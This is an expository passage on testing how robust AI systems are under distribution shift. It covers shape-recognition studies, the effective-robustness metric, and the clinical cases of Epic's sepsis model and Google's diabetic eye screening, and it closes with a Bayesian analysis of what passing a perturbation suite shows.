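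The largest recent comparison was published in *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), some pictures were black silhouettes, others showed a texture such as fur without an outline, and others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the details but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on the silhouettes.

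People recognised the silhouettes, so the pictures must have contained enough information, and the networks' shortfall was avoidable. The shortfall shows that the networks are worse than people at using an outline alone, but not that they ignore outlines in ordinary photographs, which contain other information too. Experience may also explain part of the gap, because silhouettes are rare in photograph collections, while people have seen shadows and road signs all their lives.

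Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the paper treats the gap as structural, not as a problem of data or scale. Agreement among 200 networks cannot establish that on its own, because networks with different designs may have similar training data and objectives. Voss also reports that the paper's leading hypothesis is that standard training causes the preference for texture. If so, the gap is at least partly a training problem.

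Other results suggest that training affects how a system generalises. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* tested 50 people and more than 1,000 models on objects whose outlines had been broken into fragments. People stayed accurate even when the outlines were very fragmented. Most models performed near chance, but those trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance. In *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, Kar (2026) disrupted the appearance of objects in videos but preserved their motion. Most video recognition models performed poorly, but "world models", which learn by predicting what happens next, performed well.

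Voss also warns about half-hidden pedestrians and cars in fog. Kato and colleagues tested neither, and a result on silhouettes may not apply to a foggy street.

### Artificial changes and natural shifts

A natural shift is a change that nobody made for a test, such as a new hospital or a different photographer. Robustness to artificial changes would be most useful if it predicted robustness to natural shifts. Rohan Taori and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing 204 image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020).

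They first had to separate robustness from general quality. Classifiers that do better on clean pictures usually do better on shifted ones too, so a high score under a shift may show only that a classifier is good. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, that gives the usual accuracy under the shift for each level of clean accuracy, using classifiers without any special robustness training. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the epidemic model.) They then defined

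effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − β(clean accuracy)

The fit uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Suppose that moving to a second hospital lowers an ordinary system's log-odds by 0.8. The table applies this drop to three hypothetical systems.

| System | Clean accuracy | Usual accuracy at the second hospital | Actual accuracy there | Loss (points) | Effective robustness (points) |
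|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker one | 80% | 64.2% | 70% | 10 | +5.8 |
| The hospital's | 90% | 80.2% | 80% | 10 | −0.2 |
| A stronger one | 95% | 89.5% | 88% | 7 | −1.5 |

The stronger system loses the fewest points but has the lowest effective robustness. It is still the one to buy, because it makes the fewest errors at the second hospital. Researchers use effective robustness to tell whether a training method adds anything beyond general improvement, and it can't replace a tolerance for lost performance.

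A method can even raise effective robustness while making a system less accurate. If new training turned the hospital's system into the weaker one in the table, effective robustness would rise by 6 points, but accuracy at the second hospital would fall by 10. Taori and colleagues call that change in accuracy under the shift "relative robustness", and require a useful method to improve both effective and relative robustness. Few of the classifiers they tested did so, and none achieved large values of both.

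Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic distortions brought little or no robustness to the natural shifts they studied, but training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) likewise concludes from this literature that robustness to synthetic shifts doesn't necessarily imply robustness to natural ones.

Some artificial changes are exceptions because they closely imitate real ones. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 photographs with real blur and found that training methods that helped with artificial blur also helped with real blur. Both findings fit Mintun and colleagues' work on overfitting to a suite, which found that gains carry over to distortions that resemble the ones in training. The hospital can therefore expect its test of a changed glucose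 unit to predict the real event well, since a laboratory would make exactly the same change. But no set of artificial changes to old records can reproduce all the ways a second hospital would differ from the first.

After the next real network failure, the hospital can also check its suite's predictions by comparing the system's actual loss with the loss in the simulated failure. If the simulation predicted a loss of 4 points and the real loss was 9, the suite is missing something that happens in real failures.

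### When clean accuracy is a good guide

Accuracy on clean data and accuracy on shifted data are often strongly correlated. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it, but their ranking hardly changed. The new pictures were probably slightly harder for every classifier, so a loss of 11 points did not show that the classifiers generalise differently from one another. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues found similar relationships for many other shifts, including satellite pictures from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras.

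The correlation doesn't always hold, so a hospital still needs robustness tests and can't simply buy the system with the highest clean accuracy. Miller and colleagues found it was much weaker for pictures of tissue from different hospitals. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained in 2021 on pictures and captions from the web, did far better under natural shifts than its clean accuracy predicted. Later work attributed this mainly to the variety of its training pictures, not to the captions.

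Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy counts against the benchmarks that show it. If a shift reverses a shortcut, so that the feature now points to the wrong answer, models that rely more on the shortcut do better on clean data and worse under the shift, and the two accuracies do not rise together. Because the two do rise together on most popular benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks do not contain the kind of shift that would expose shortcuts. A good result on such a benchmark is then weak evidence that a model does not rely on shortcuts.

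### A sepsis model and an eye test

Two well-known clinical failures show that performance can be lost in different ways. One was the Epic Sepsis Model, the warning system whose alerts multiplied during COVID-19, which comes with Epic's widely used patient-record software. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a test on patients from outside the model's development. It covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The AUC was 0.63, although Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold in use, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 sepsis cases. It missed 67% of cases, and 88% of the stays it flagged had no sepsis.

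Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures may come from the labels. The Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the right answer changed for some patients. The first premise fails for those patients, and the gap may therefore overstate how badly the model generalised. But the many missed patients are a problem under any reasonable definition of sepsis.

A further study from Michigan, published in 2024, suggests that the model relied on a shortcut. It detected when doctors already suspected sepsis, which is useless for warning them. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures and antibiotics, and these orders leave traces in the record. When the researchers used only the model's scores from before doctors had shown such suspicion, the model did about as well as guessing.

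A perturbation suite could have caught this before anybody bought the model. The tester takes old records of sepsis patients, cuts each one off just before the first culture or antibiotic order, and measures the model's performance on what is left. Some loss is unavoidable because early sepsis is harder to recognise, but a fall to the level of guessing would have been a clear warning. This test can't detect differences between Michigan and other hospitals. To find those, a hospital has to run the model on its own patients for a while without showing anyone the alerts. In 2022, according to the news site STAT, Epic adopted a more common definition of sepsis and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data.

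The other failure involved a Google system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and had matched specialists in earlier tests. Emma Beede and colleagues followed its use in 11 clinics in Thailand and reported in 2020 that it had rejected 393 of the first 1,838 photographs, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Nurses often took the pictures in rooms they could not darken properly. Patients with rejected pictures had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if they had no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also made queues longer.

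The system abstained on these patients rather than misdiagnosing them, so its accuracy on the pictures it graded would have looked fine. A suite could have revealed the problem by darkening good photographs to the levels found in the clinics and counting how many the system still graded. It could also have simulated slow connections. But it would not have revealed that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part, to spare them an unnecessary journey.

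Later results suggest that the system's diagnoses had generalised well from the start. In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The system found 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for specialists. In 2025 Arthur Brant and colleagues checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites in southern India where the system was in routine use. It found 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. But only 3,941 patients had photographs good enough to grade, and better cameras and darker rooms would help the remaining 13% more than a better network would.

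### What a pass shows

A system can pass every perturbation in a suite and still rely on a shortcut. Suppose the hospital's system uses the name of the ward, which happens to predict urgency. None of the 14 perturbations changes the ward, so the system passes them all, but it then fails when the hospital merges two wards.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a pass should count. Suppose that before the test the hospital thinks it equally likely that the system relies on the ward name and that it doesn't. A system that doesn't has a 90% chance of passing, and one that does has a 60% chance, because most perturbations leave the ward name alone. After a pass, the probability that the system relies on the ward name is

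(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

After a failure it is

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 80%

A failure changes the estimate three times as much as a pass does. Suppose the hospital adds a perturbation that swaps ward names between patients, and that a system relying on ward names has only a 5% chance of passing the larger suite, while a sound system still has a 90% chance. After a pass, the probability that the system uses the shortcut drops to about 5%.

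If all 14 perturbations leave the ward name unchanged, passing all of them is hardly more informative about this shortcut than passing one. Passing many perturbations that don't target the right feature would still be strong evidence if each had an independent chance of exposing the shortcut.

Targeted perturbations can test only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Nobody at Case Western would have thought of pixel noise as a way to measure an alloy without first looking at what the network used. Records from a second hospital can expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of, because its wards, markers and habits are different. If the system does well on those records, many shortcuts become less likely at once. If it does badly, the hospital can go back to changing one feature at a time to find out why.
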